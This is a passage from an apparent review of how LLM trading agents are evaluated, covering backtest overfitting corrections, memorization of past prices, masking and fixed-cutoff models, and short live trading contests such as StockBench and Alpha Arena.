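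Suppose the winner among the 38 has a Sharpe ratio of 2.5. If it were the only trial, the expected best would be zero and the same calculation would give more than 0.99. With 38 trials, the deflated ratio is about 0.63, far below the 0.95 researchers usually require. Luck alone would produce a winner with a ratio of 2.5 or more in about one in five such contests. The probability that the strategy has skill also depends on how common skill is, so none of these numbers measures it. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists mistaking such numbers for that probability among five common errors, along with reporting a ratio without its significance.

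The correction works only if researchers count their trials honestly. A related measure, the probability of backtest overfitting, uses the daily returns of every variant they tried. Researchers divide the test period into, say, 16 equal blocks and go through all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. For each choice, they find the variant with the best Sharpe ratio in the chosen blocks and rank it against the other variants in the remaining eight. The measure is the share of choices in which that variant ranks in the lower half. If no variant has any skill, it should be around 50 percent. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, cites a proposal by Bailey and co-authors to reject a strategy when the figure exceeds 5 percent. The method can't detect look-ahead bias, because a strategy that uses tomorrow's prices does well in every block.

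### Do good backtests predict good results?

Quantopian was an online platform where users wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 Quantopian strategies with their performance on at least six months of market data from after the strategies were finished. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16. Annual returns in the backtest and in the later period were negatively correlated. Backtests predicted a strategy's volatility better than its returns.

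The relationship is weak partly because the later period is short. Over about eight months, the Sharpe ratios have standard errors of around 1.2. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 15 percent of the variation in the later ratios. The backtests explained much less, 2.5 percent, but that doesn't mean they contain almost no information.

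### FINSABER: the same agents over twenty years

Published tests of trading agents are even shorter. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists seven agents with a stated test period, and five of them ran for a year or less. TradingAgents, for example, traded three stocks for three months, which gives a Sharpe ratio with an error of 2. Li, Kim and colleagues built a framework, FINSABER, to test such agents over longer periods and on more stocks. They could run only agents with public code, which left FinMem and FinAgent, an agent that also reads price charts.

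They began by repeating FinMem's original test on four of its five stocks, adding broker commissions and using two newer models. On Tesla, where Yu and colleagues had reported a return of 61.8 percent, FinMem returned 19.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 percent with GPT-4o. All eight reruns were below the published figures. This isn't an exact replication, since the model, the costs and the return formula all differ, though an advantage that depended on one particular model would still be fragile.

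Li, Kim and colleagues also argue that two more months were enough to turn FinMem's 23 percent gain on Microsoft into a 22 percent loss. That evidence is weaker because the loss figure comes from the paper on FinCon, a competing agent, whose researchers ran FinMem themselves, and differences in setup may explain part of the change.

The main experiment covers 2004 to 2024. At the start of each year, a selection rule picks stocks from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those later delisted. One rule picks five stocks at random, another picks those that have recently risen the most, and others look for low volatility or a diversified group. Selecting stocks this way removes most survivorship bias and stops anyone from choosing famous winners such as Tesla. Each agent then trades every selected stock separately for a year, and the results are averages over stocks and years.

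| Method | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Random stocks: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |

ARIMA, a statistical forecasting method decades older than language models, had a higher Sharpe ratio than both agents in each of these experiments. FinAgent earned the highest return on recent winners, but with large swings. After allowing for its exposure to the market, its excess return was 6.6 percent a year, with a p-value of 0.35, so chance could easily explain it. The differences between buy and hold and the two agents were statistically significant on random stocks, recent winners and low-volatility stocks. However, stocks move together within a year, so the tests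 may overstate how certain these differences are.

FinMem also traded too much. Its commissions, as a share of the account, were five to nine times as high as FinAgent's. Both agents were too cautious in years when the market rose by at least 20 percent and lost more than buy and hold in years when it fell by at least 20 percent. The evidence for the larger losses is limited, since 2008 is the only calendar year in the sample with such a fall.

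The models did worse than buy and hold, even though they may have memorized some of these years from their training data, which should have helped them. The long tests weaken the claims made for these two agents. But they used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, so they don't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 could trade profitably.

Reporting has improved only partly since then. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined, 50 report training and test periods in the right order, 48 report controls for survivorship bias and 47 report trading costs.

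### Backtests as a cheap filter

FINSABER is itself a set of backtests, and its evidence would be hard to get any other way. Its main experiment cost about $700 in model fees, whereas live trading would take two decades to produce a comparable record. Realistic backtests are also good for rejecting strategies, because a strategy that loses money after costs over two decades of varied markets is a poor candidate for real money. López de Prado and colleagues still consider the Sharpe ratio useful for selecting strategies if researchers report its error and correct for the number of trials.

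In a guest post about DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning product, Wiecki reports that a model trained on many features of Quantopian's backtests predicted later performance much better than the Sharpe ratio alone did.

The filter's reliability depends mostly on the length of the test. Suppose 10 of 100 strategies have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other 90 have no skill. Suppose also that the backtest is free of leaks, markets stay broadly the same, and a researcher keeps every strategy with a backtest Sharpe ratio above 0.5. With ten years of data, about nine of the good strategies and five of the bad ones pass, which raises the share of good ones from 10 to 65 percent. With half a year of data, as in FinMem's test, about six good and 33 bad ones pass, and the share rises only to 16 percent.

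## 2025 to 2026: separating skill from memory of past prices

A longer backtest gives a more accurate Sharpe ratio, but it also includes more years covered by a language model's training data. For example, most of FINSABER's twenty years fall before the training cutoff of the model that traded them. From 2025 on, researchers tried to measure how much of a backtest's profit comes from memory, and to build tests in which memory helps little.

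### How the outcome gets into the model

Training text includes articles about an event and articles about what happened next. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients. The next day its share price rose by as much as 318 percent, and the press covered the story for months. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the stock had gone up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of 99.99 percent. A backtest that included the original headline would have counted the same answer as a good forecast.

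Limiting the prompt to documents from before the decision date doesn't remove a model's memory of past prices, because that memory is in its parameters. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that forecasts about the training period therefore can't measure skill. A correct forecast may come from analysis or from recall, and a wrong one doesn't show that the model has no memory of the outcome, because it may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know it.

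Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after 2010, then asked it for US economic growth in each quarter. The model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5 percent for 97.6 percent of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent of later ones. When the question itself repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and got 69 percent of the others right. It appeared to follow the instruction more closely, but its answers don't show whether it was forecasting or withholding what it had memorized.

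Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest a simple test for identifying the tasks at risk: ask whether an analyst's answer would change if she knew what happened later. By this test, copying a reported figure from a document is not at risk. Judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing is, because a model trained after the 2008 crisis may read the article as a warning, and deciding what to buy is clearly at risk too.

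### What models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how much GPT-4o had memorized by asking it for past values without giving it any data. The version they used has a training cutoff of October 2023.

| Value requested | Average error, 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.5% | 13.0% |
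| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.8% | 20.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Economic growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |

Many of the earlier answers were exact. For the monthly change in American payrolls from October 2014 to September 2023, the average error rounds to zero. After the cutoff, nearly all of the error in the index levels came from answers that were too low, as expected if the model repeated old levels while the market rose.

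Recent prices in the prompt can hide this difference. When the prompt also included the previous two days' closing values, the model's average error on the S&P 500 was 0.50 percent before the cutoff and 0.64 percent after it, because an index rarely moves much in a day. But the model got the direction of the day's move right 81 percent of the time before the cutoff and only 54 percent of the time after it.

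GPT-4o recalled the share prices of large companies more accurately than those of small ones. For month-end prices from 2014 to September 2023, its average error was 3.2 percent for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2 percent for the smallest fifth. Memory of past prices is therefore most likely to distort backtests on famous stocks, such as those of FinMem and InvestorBench.

Other models have memorized similar information. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FinLake-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions covering January 2022 to June 2023. One question asks for the closing price of NVIDIA, the chip maker, on March 15, 2022, and an answer within 1 percent of $229.73 earns full marks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 scored about 85 percent on prices and 93 percent on how stocks reacted to events.

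### How much memory adds to trading results

A model that can recite a price when asked doesn't necessarily use it when trading. Li, Zeng and colleagues therefore ran five agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on Nasdaq-100 stocks in two half-years, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data covered the first period but not the second. The market rose by similar amounts, 13.8 and 13.4 percent, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower in the second period and their returns were 50 to 72 percent lower.

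These falls are weaker evidence than they seem. The difference between two independent half-year Sharpe ratios has a standard error of 2, so a fall of 60 percent would exceed two standard errors only if the agent's 2021 ratio was above about 6.7. All five agents did worse, but they ran on the same model and traded the same stocks, so their results are far from independent.

In a second experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues changed the agents' inputs at 30 points in time for each of ten well-known stocks. They removed or altered news such as earnings reports, replaced prices with averages or random series, and changed technical indicators. FinMem still gave the same prediction 82 percent of the time, while TradingAgents, the most responsive of the five agents, did so 69 percent of the time. The agents' predictions clearly depended little on their inputs, but memory is only one possible reason.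 An agent that picked "buy" at random 80 percent of the time and "hold" otherwise would also repeat 68 percent of its answers. Running the same experiment on dates after the cutoff would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Zeng and colleagues, who deliberately put the answers into the training data. They trained two small models on data from 2020 to 2022 about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52 to 72 percent for one model and from 55 to 77 percent for the other. On data outside the training data, their accuracy fell by about a fifth.

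Gao and his co-authors looked for the effect of memory within the training period. They repeated the Kodak query for many companies and dates, each time letting the model answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The lookahead propensity (LAP) is the probability that the model claims to know:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

They then estimated how well the model's forecasts from news headlines predicted the next day's return:

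return = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP) + error

If d is positive, forecasts work better where the model is more likely to have seen the outcome, which suggests that memory is helping. In the training period, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 points to this, or about a third. In a similar test of forecasts of companies' investment spending, it added about 12 percent.

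After Llama's cutoff in December 2023, LAP dropped to almost zero and d was no longer distinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation, but widely reported events may also have more informative headlines, and the test can't detect that effect when LAP is near zero on every date. The more convincing result is that the direction the model recalled without any headline predicted returns in the training period. The test takes little compute, but it needs the model's answer probabilities, which not every vendor provides. It also detects contamination without removing it.

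### Testing after the cutoff

The only complete remedy is to test a model on events that happened after its training data ends. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did this by asking ChatGPT to forecast American inflation in real time. These forecasts were mostly inaccurate and out of date, although its forecasts for past dates had been comparable to established benchmarks.

The drawback of testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff is that the record is short and starts over with each new model. Some studies report a long backtest as their main result and add a few months of later data as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check is not enough, because a small sample can't reliably detect even a large contribution from memory.

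The stated cutoff may also be wrong. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an audit, HindsightBench, in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the date their vendors gave. This error only makes testers exclude months they could have used. Knowledge of events after the stated date, which Kong and colleagues warned about, would invalidate the test. All six of the 2026 models in HindsightBench still showed hindsight when they could see the date of the economic data.

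### Models with a fixed cutoff

Developers can instead train a model only on text from before a chosen date and backtest it on the years that follow. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared ordinary models with Pitinf, a commercial family of models with an effective cutoff of January 2020. Each model set the portfolio weights of five large technology stocks once a month, from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Holding the five stocks returned about 25 percent in each period. The table shows how many percentage points each model or rule earned above that.

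| Model or rule | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Buying the recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 |

The ordinary models lost 15 to 22 points between the two periods, and Pitinf-Large lost nothing. Memory of past prices would produce this pattern, but random weights, which have no memory, also did 10 points worse in 2024. Each period has only five stocks and six decisions, so the results are mainly useful for demonstrating the method.

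Fixed-cutoff models can also help estimate the size of the bias. Ren and colleagues report that a strategy using forecasts from ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with a separate model for each year, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. At least 54 to 62 percent of the apparent predictability would therefore be genuine. The true share could be higher, since the unrestricted models may be better at reading the news. An earlier series, ChronoBERT, found only a modest bias when models predicted next-day returns from news. One plausible reason is that few articles mention the daily price moves of ordinary stocks.

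Training a new model for every year is expensive, so fixed-cutoff models tend to be smaller and weaker than the ones investors want to test.

### Filtering and suppressing recall

A less demanding approach is to keep the ordinary model and discard predictions that seem to come from memory. MemGuard-Alpha, whose developers withdrew its Sharpe ratio of 4.11, does this with membership inference, a group of methods that use a model's output probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a given text. Roy and colleagues applied five such methods to seven models and 50 large American stocks.

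After Roy and colleagues put all models on the same scale, the scores were little better than guessing at showing which models had a given date in their training data. Results were between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before this adjustment, they had reached 0.99, but different models produce scores of different sizes for the same text, and the methods were mostly picking up those differences. No filter improved risk-adjusted returns after costs, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so stronger memories in larger models might be easier to detect.

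FinCAD, the method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leaves the predictions in and tries to subtract the memory from them. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible word a score. FinCAD computes these scores twice, once with the financial data in the prompt and once with a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers about the stock and date. It then combines them:

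adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when it has the data, so the probability of "buy" is 73 percent if these are the only options. From memory alone, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0. With α at 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5 and the probability of "buy" drops to 50 percent. FinCAD sets α separately for each stock and date. It is high when the model is unusually confident about that date and zero when the model is no more confident than usual, so that a general bias toward a company doesn't count as memory.

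In tests with five small models and five very large companies, FinCAD's largest average reduction in a model's 2010 to 2020 returns was 67 percent. For the three larger models, average Sharpe ratios in 2025, after the cutoff, changed by no more than 0.10, which suggests that FinCAD leaves other reasoning mostly unchanged. It had less effect on the ranking of eleven models, raising the rank correlation between their 2010 to 2020 and 2025 results from 0.78 to 0.85. The uncorrected backtests had already ranked them in much the same order as the 2025 results. FinCAD needs access to a model's internal scores, which rules out most commercial models.

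*Profit Mirage* proposes having the model write strategy code instead of making each decision. On Apple and Tesla, code generation alone still left 62 and 67 percent of decisions unchanged after the inputs changed, about as many as with the best trading agents. The full system, FactFin, lowered this share to about a third. But FactFin selects strategies partly for scoring low on this measure, so the improvement isn't independent evidence that they no longer rely on remembered prices.

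### Hiding names and dates

Anonymization removes the names and dates that would prompt a model to recall past prices, but it works badly on long documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from chief executives' opening statements on quarterly results. GPT-4o still identified the company in every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31 percent of those from small companies. Anonymization works better on single headlines. For the largest tenth of companies, the model named the right one for 7.5 percent of masked headlines, hardly more than the 7.0 percent expected from always naming the company with the most headlines.

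Masking can also remove information that an honest analyst would use, such as the fact that a company is a bank. Roy and colleagues cite work in which this loss could do more harm than look-ahead bias. But Ren and colleagues describe a study by Glasserman and Lin in which masking helped. GPT-3.5 rated headlines with and without the company's name, and the masked headlines led to better returns within the training period. When the name was visible, the model's general associations with the company skewed its ratings of the news, which hurt returns more than memory helped them.

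### KTD-FIN: masked trading on Chinese stocks

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with an analysis of where the returns came from. In its benchmark, KTD-FIN, an agent starts with one million yuan and can buy shares in any of the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index. Each day it looks up data with six tools and submits orders, which the simulator fills at the next day's opening price. Trading costs are 0.05 percent for purchases and 0.15 percent for sales. The agent sees prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company reports.

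The benchmark has four versions. One shows real names and dates, one hides only the names, one hides only the dates, and one hides both. The last replaces each stock's name with a label like "asset_0042" and each date with a day number. A program translates between real and masked names whenever the agent uses a tool, so the real names never reach the model. The returns and other numbers stay accurate.

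Zhu, Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of masking most closely on Step-3.5-Flash, a model from StepFun, where several of them work. With real names, the model justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai by calling it the "liquor leader", which it couldn't have learned from prices. With everything masked, it mentioned only returns, ranks and volatility. Given a list of stocks but no market data, it traded if the names were real and held cash if they were masked.

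The researchers also asked ten models to identify stocks and dates from the masked data. None named the right stock more than 3.0 percent of the time, although random guessing would achieve only 0.3 percent. The masking hid dates less well. GLM-5.1 came within seven trading days of the right date in 16 percent of cases, against 1.9 percent for guessing. A model that knows the date may remember how the whole market moved next. The test also used single snapshots, whereas an agent that trades for two years sees much more of each stock's history.

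Masking had little effect on returns. In ten periods of about two months each, it lowered the median return of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points and raised that of Step-3.5-Flash by 0.3 points. Trading fees, rather than lost memory, could explain nearly all of Claude Opus 4.7's decline. It traded more than three times as much when the data were masked, and at the benchmark's fees the extra trading would cost about 0.9 points over two months.

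### Where the returns came from

In the main comparison, ten models traded on the fully masked data from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus came first with a return of 85.3 percent, while the index gained 36.9 percent. On an ordinary leaderboard, this result would look like skill at picking stocks.

KTD-FIN checks this by splitting each day's stock returns into parts:

stock's return = common return + sum of (exposure to style × return of style) + remainder

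The common return is the part that all stocks share, and it represents the market. A style is a trait that many stocks have to different degrees, such as high volatility or a strong rise over the past year. The benchmark uses nine styles and measures each stock's exposure to them before the day begins. The return left after removing the common and style parts is specific to each stock, and adding it up over the agent's holdings gives the return from stock selection.

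Suppose the common return is 0.5 percent on a day when stocks that have recently risen earn an extra 0.3 percent per unit of exposure. An agent with an exposure of 1 to that style and none to the others should earn 0.8 percent. If it earns 0.7 percent, it lost 0.1 percentage points through its stock selection, even though it beat the market.

| Model | Return | From the market | From style | From selection |
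|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
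| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The three parts for Qwen3.6-Plus add up to 70.3, while its return is 85.3. The return is the median of several runs, whereas the split is their average and probably sums daily returns without compounding them. Despite this difference, the market and style account for all of the profit, and selection slightly reduced it. On average, the ten models favored stocks that had risen strongly in recent trading days, were near their one-year high and were more volatile than average. Such stocks did well in this period, and a simple rule could also have selected them.

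Ranking the models by selection instead of return also moves Claude Opus 4.7 from fourth to first and GPT-5.5 from second to sixth. For the lowest-ranked models, part of the loss from selection may be trading costs, which the table does not list separately. Kimi K2.6 traded about 85 times the value of its portfolio a year, which at these fees costs roughly 8.5 percent of the account.

A selection return near zero doesn't prove that Qwen3.6-Plus has no skill. If the stock-specific part of its returns had a volatility of 10 percent a year, the total over this period would have a standard error of about 15 points, so either moderate skill or moderate weakness could produce −0.7. The split between selection and style returns also depends on which styles are chosen, and favoring the right styles at the right time could itself be a skill. The agents also had no news or company reports, so they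 couldn't use what language models do best, which is interpreting text.

Conventional methods did at least as well on this kind of data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues trained 18 machine-learning models on nine factors computed from earlier prices and volumes. Fourteen of them beat the index, compared with five of the ten language models. The best machine-learning model returned 86.6 percent with a maximum drawdown of 7.4 percent, while Qwen3.6-Plus's account fell by as much as 24.5 percent.

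## 2025 to 2026: trading tests on new and live market data

From 2025 on, other researchers tested models on market data from after the models' training cutoffs, instead of masking old prices to reuse them. Some replayed the most recent months, and others let the models trade as prices came in, mostly with simulated money.

The main argument for live tests is that a model's training data can't contain prices that don't exist yet. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Travel is Cheating*, compare backtesting a model on years covered by its training data to time travel. Live tests can also include the real costs of trading, which can only be estimated in a backtest. And if the organizers publish every decision as it happens, nobody can pick a favorable period afterwards or leave out a bad run. The argument about costs applies mainly to Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money,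 because StockBench, DeepFund and LiveTradeBench use simulated money and include no fees or slippage.

### StockBench: a replay of recent months

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on the 82 trading days from March 3 to June 30, 2025. Each agent started with $100,000 and could trade the 20 most heavily weighted stocks in the Dow Jones index. Every morning it received the opening prices, its own holdings and recent actions, and up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. It could request figures such as the dividend yield for stocks it selected, and then decided whether to increase, reduce or keep each position. The comparison portfolio, which put equal amounts into all 20 stocks on the first day and held them, returned 0.4 percent, with a maximum drawdown of 15.2 percent.

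Eight of the 13 models earned more than this portfolio, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns. A Qwen3 model earned the most, at 2.5 percent, while GPT-5 earned 0.3 percent. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that most models struggled to beat the portfolio.

These differences are small compared with the randomness in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues ran every agent three times on identical prices and news, and the returns of GPT-OSS-120B had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 percentage points across runs. The choice of stocks also mattered, as Kimi-K2 lost 4.6 percent when it could trade only five Dow stocks and gained 3.2 percent with ten.

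The test period mattered even more. Every model did worse than the passive portfolio from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. The smaller drawdowns in the main test may therefore be due more to the starting date than to the agents' caution. The agents began in March with only cash, and some may not have invested all of it by the time prices dropped in early April.

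A replay also goes out of date once newer models have been trained on data from the period it covers. A model released in late 2026, for example, was probably trained on data from the spring of 2025.

### Live prices and simulated money

DeepFund, a benchmark by Li, Shi and their co-authors, tested nine models over 24 trading days, from March 17 to April 17, 2025. The agents traded the five largest holdings of Berkshire Hathaway. In each agent, one model plays four analysts and a portfolio manager. The analysts study price patterns, company news, government policy and trades by company insiders, and each rates the stock as bullish, bearish or neutral. The portfolio manager turns the ratings into orders.

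Grok 3 mini gained 1.1 percent, and the other eight models lost between 1.9 and 8.1 percent. Eight of the nine did worse than the paper's buy-and-hold figures, which differ by model, probably because each reflects that model's own first purchases. But seven of the nine beat the S&P 500, which lost 6.9 percent over the same period. Much of the difference comes from holding cash, which reduces losses in a falling market regardless of trading skill. Grok invested only about 40 percent of its money at the start.

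Part of this test was probably a replay too. The paper lists four of its nine models as released in April 2025, so they could not have traded live in March unless the researchers had early access.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each model saw its holdings, recent prices and summaries of news articles, and chose what percentage of its account to put into each asset or keep in cash. On 15 American stocks, all 21 models made money, with returns from 1.8 percent for a Qwen3 model to 6.3 percent for GPT-4.1. The results include no comparison portfolio, so they don't show whether any model beat the market. The models also traded ten contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession or a ceasefire. On these contracts, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and the worst lost 58 percent.

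*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as trading agents that had to find their own information. It gave them their holdings, current prices and tools for searching the web, reading news, calculating and placing orders. The agents traded the Nasdaq-100 stocks every hour and 50 large Chinese stocks every day from October 1 to November 7, 2025, and ten cryptocurrencies from November 1 to 14. On American stocks, MiniMax-M2 earned 9.6 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 8.4 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. In China, no model matched the index, which rose 1.7 percent. All six lost money on cryptocurrencies, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 lost less than the index.

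### What the returns can establish

The table shows the length of each test and the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over that time.

| Test | Trading days | Comparison portfolio | Agents that beat it | Standard error of the Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 82 | 20 stocks in equal amounts | 8 of 13 | 1.8 |
| DeepFund | 24 | Buy and hold | 1 of 9 | 3.2 |
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 50 | None | – | 2.2 |
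| AI-Trader, American stocks | 28 | Nasdaq-100 fund | 3 of 6 | 3.0 |
| AI-Trader, Chinese stocks | 22 | SSE 50 index | 0 of 6 | 3.4 |
| AI-Trader, cryptocurrencies | 14 | CD5 index | 1 of 6 | 5.1 |

Agents beat the comparison portfolio in 13 of 40 cases, so most struggled to beat buying and holding, except in StockBench. But the tests are too short to distinguish a bad investor from an unlucky one. An investor with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would still lose money in almost four out of ten tests as short as DeepFund's. Trading every hour doesn't reduce the error, which depends on how long the test lasts and hardly at all on the number of trades.

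For the same reason, the researchers' explanations for particular results are weakly supported. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents beat the market more easily in the United States than in China because government policy drives prices more in China, but they have about one month of data from each country.

Tests from 2026 are not much longer. The live mode of *PortBench* (2026) ran for 12 trading days in July, which gives a standard error of 4.6 for the Sharpe ratio. *NextFund* (2026), a platform for comparing agents in China, Hong Kong and the United States, uses periods of one quarter, for which the error is about 2. Researchers would need about six years of side-by-side trading to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 between two agents' Sharpe ratios, even if the agents' daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, and vendors replace their models much sooner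 than that.

### Alpha Arena: real money

Nof1, an American AI research company, runs Alpha Arena, in which models trade with real money without human intervention. The figures below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a news article on Alpha Arena's first two seasons.

The first season ran for 17 days, from October 18 to November 4, 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track a cryptocurrency's price and never expire. Their inputs included prices and order books but no news. The models could use leverage of up to 20 times, at which a 5 percent price move against a position wipes out the money behind it.

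| Model | Return | Final account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $3,734 |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $43,200. The Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 4.6 over such a short period, and the season had no Bitcoin portfolio for comparison, so Qwen's win is no evidence of skill. The models did trade differently. Qwen made 43 trades and spent most of the season in cash, while Gemini made 238. Sina attributes part of Gemini's loss to fees and slippage but doesn't quantify them.

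The next season, called 1.5, ran from November 20 to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of six American technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had four accounts of $10,000. One had no special conditions, one had strict rules for cutting losses, one let the model see its rivals' results, and one allowed maximum leverage. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their combined $320,000. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.1 percent over its four accounts and 34.6 percent in the one where it could see its rivals' results.

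Qwen traded very differently this time. In the version with visible rivals it made 1,418 trades, compared with 158 for Grok 4.20. If the average trade were worth a fifth of the account and cost 0.05 percent of its value, trading costs over the two weeks would use up about 14 percent of Qwen's account and less than 2 percent of Grok's. Heavy losses in a short contest are therefore somewhat more informative than gains, because a trader pays costs on every trade, whatever the market does.

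Nof1 also found that small changes in the prompt's wording caused large changes in how often a model traded, how much it risked and whether it bet on rising or falling prices. The ranking therefore partly reflects how each model reacted to one prompt.

Season 2 had not begun by November 27, 2026. According to Sina, it will focus on Nof1's own models, with web search and a longer trading period. Flat Circle has compared 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two.

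### PolyBench: good forecasts that lose money

A model can forecast most events correctly and still lose money. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price works like a probability. If a model buys contracts on ten events at 95 cents each and is right about nine of them, it spends $9.50 and gets back $9.00.

The displayed price also applies only to a limited number of contracts. Suppose the model correctly gives an event a 60 percent chance, and sellers offer 100 contracts at 55 cents, 200 at 62 cents and 300 at 66 cents. Buying the first 100 brings an expected profit of $5. An agent that orders all 600 pays $377 for contracts worth $360 on average.

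PolyBench, a 2026 benchmark based on live Polymarket data, accounts for the order book. Hua and colleagues report that models with accurate and confident forecasts did not always make money, and that thin order books and slippage changed the ranking considerably. LiveTradeBench instead assumes that agents can trade any amount at the displayed price. The agents' losses on Polymarket might have been even larger with real orders.

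### Do better models trade better?

Yu, Li and You compared their trading results with scores from LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. The rank correlation between LMArena scores and trading returns was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They conclude that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it trades. Fan and colleagues conclude the same from AI-Trader, where GPT-5 did worse than the Nasdaq-100 fund.

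The stock correlation would probably be close to zero even if ability mattered, because the returns are noisy. Suppose all 21 models in LiveTradeBench were equally skilled and their daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for portfolios built from the same 15 stocks. Over 50 days, luck alone would give their Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the actual figure is 0.63. The stock ranking therefore shows no clear sign of differences in skill, and no test score could be expected to predict it.

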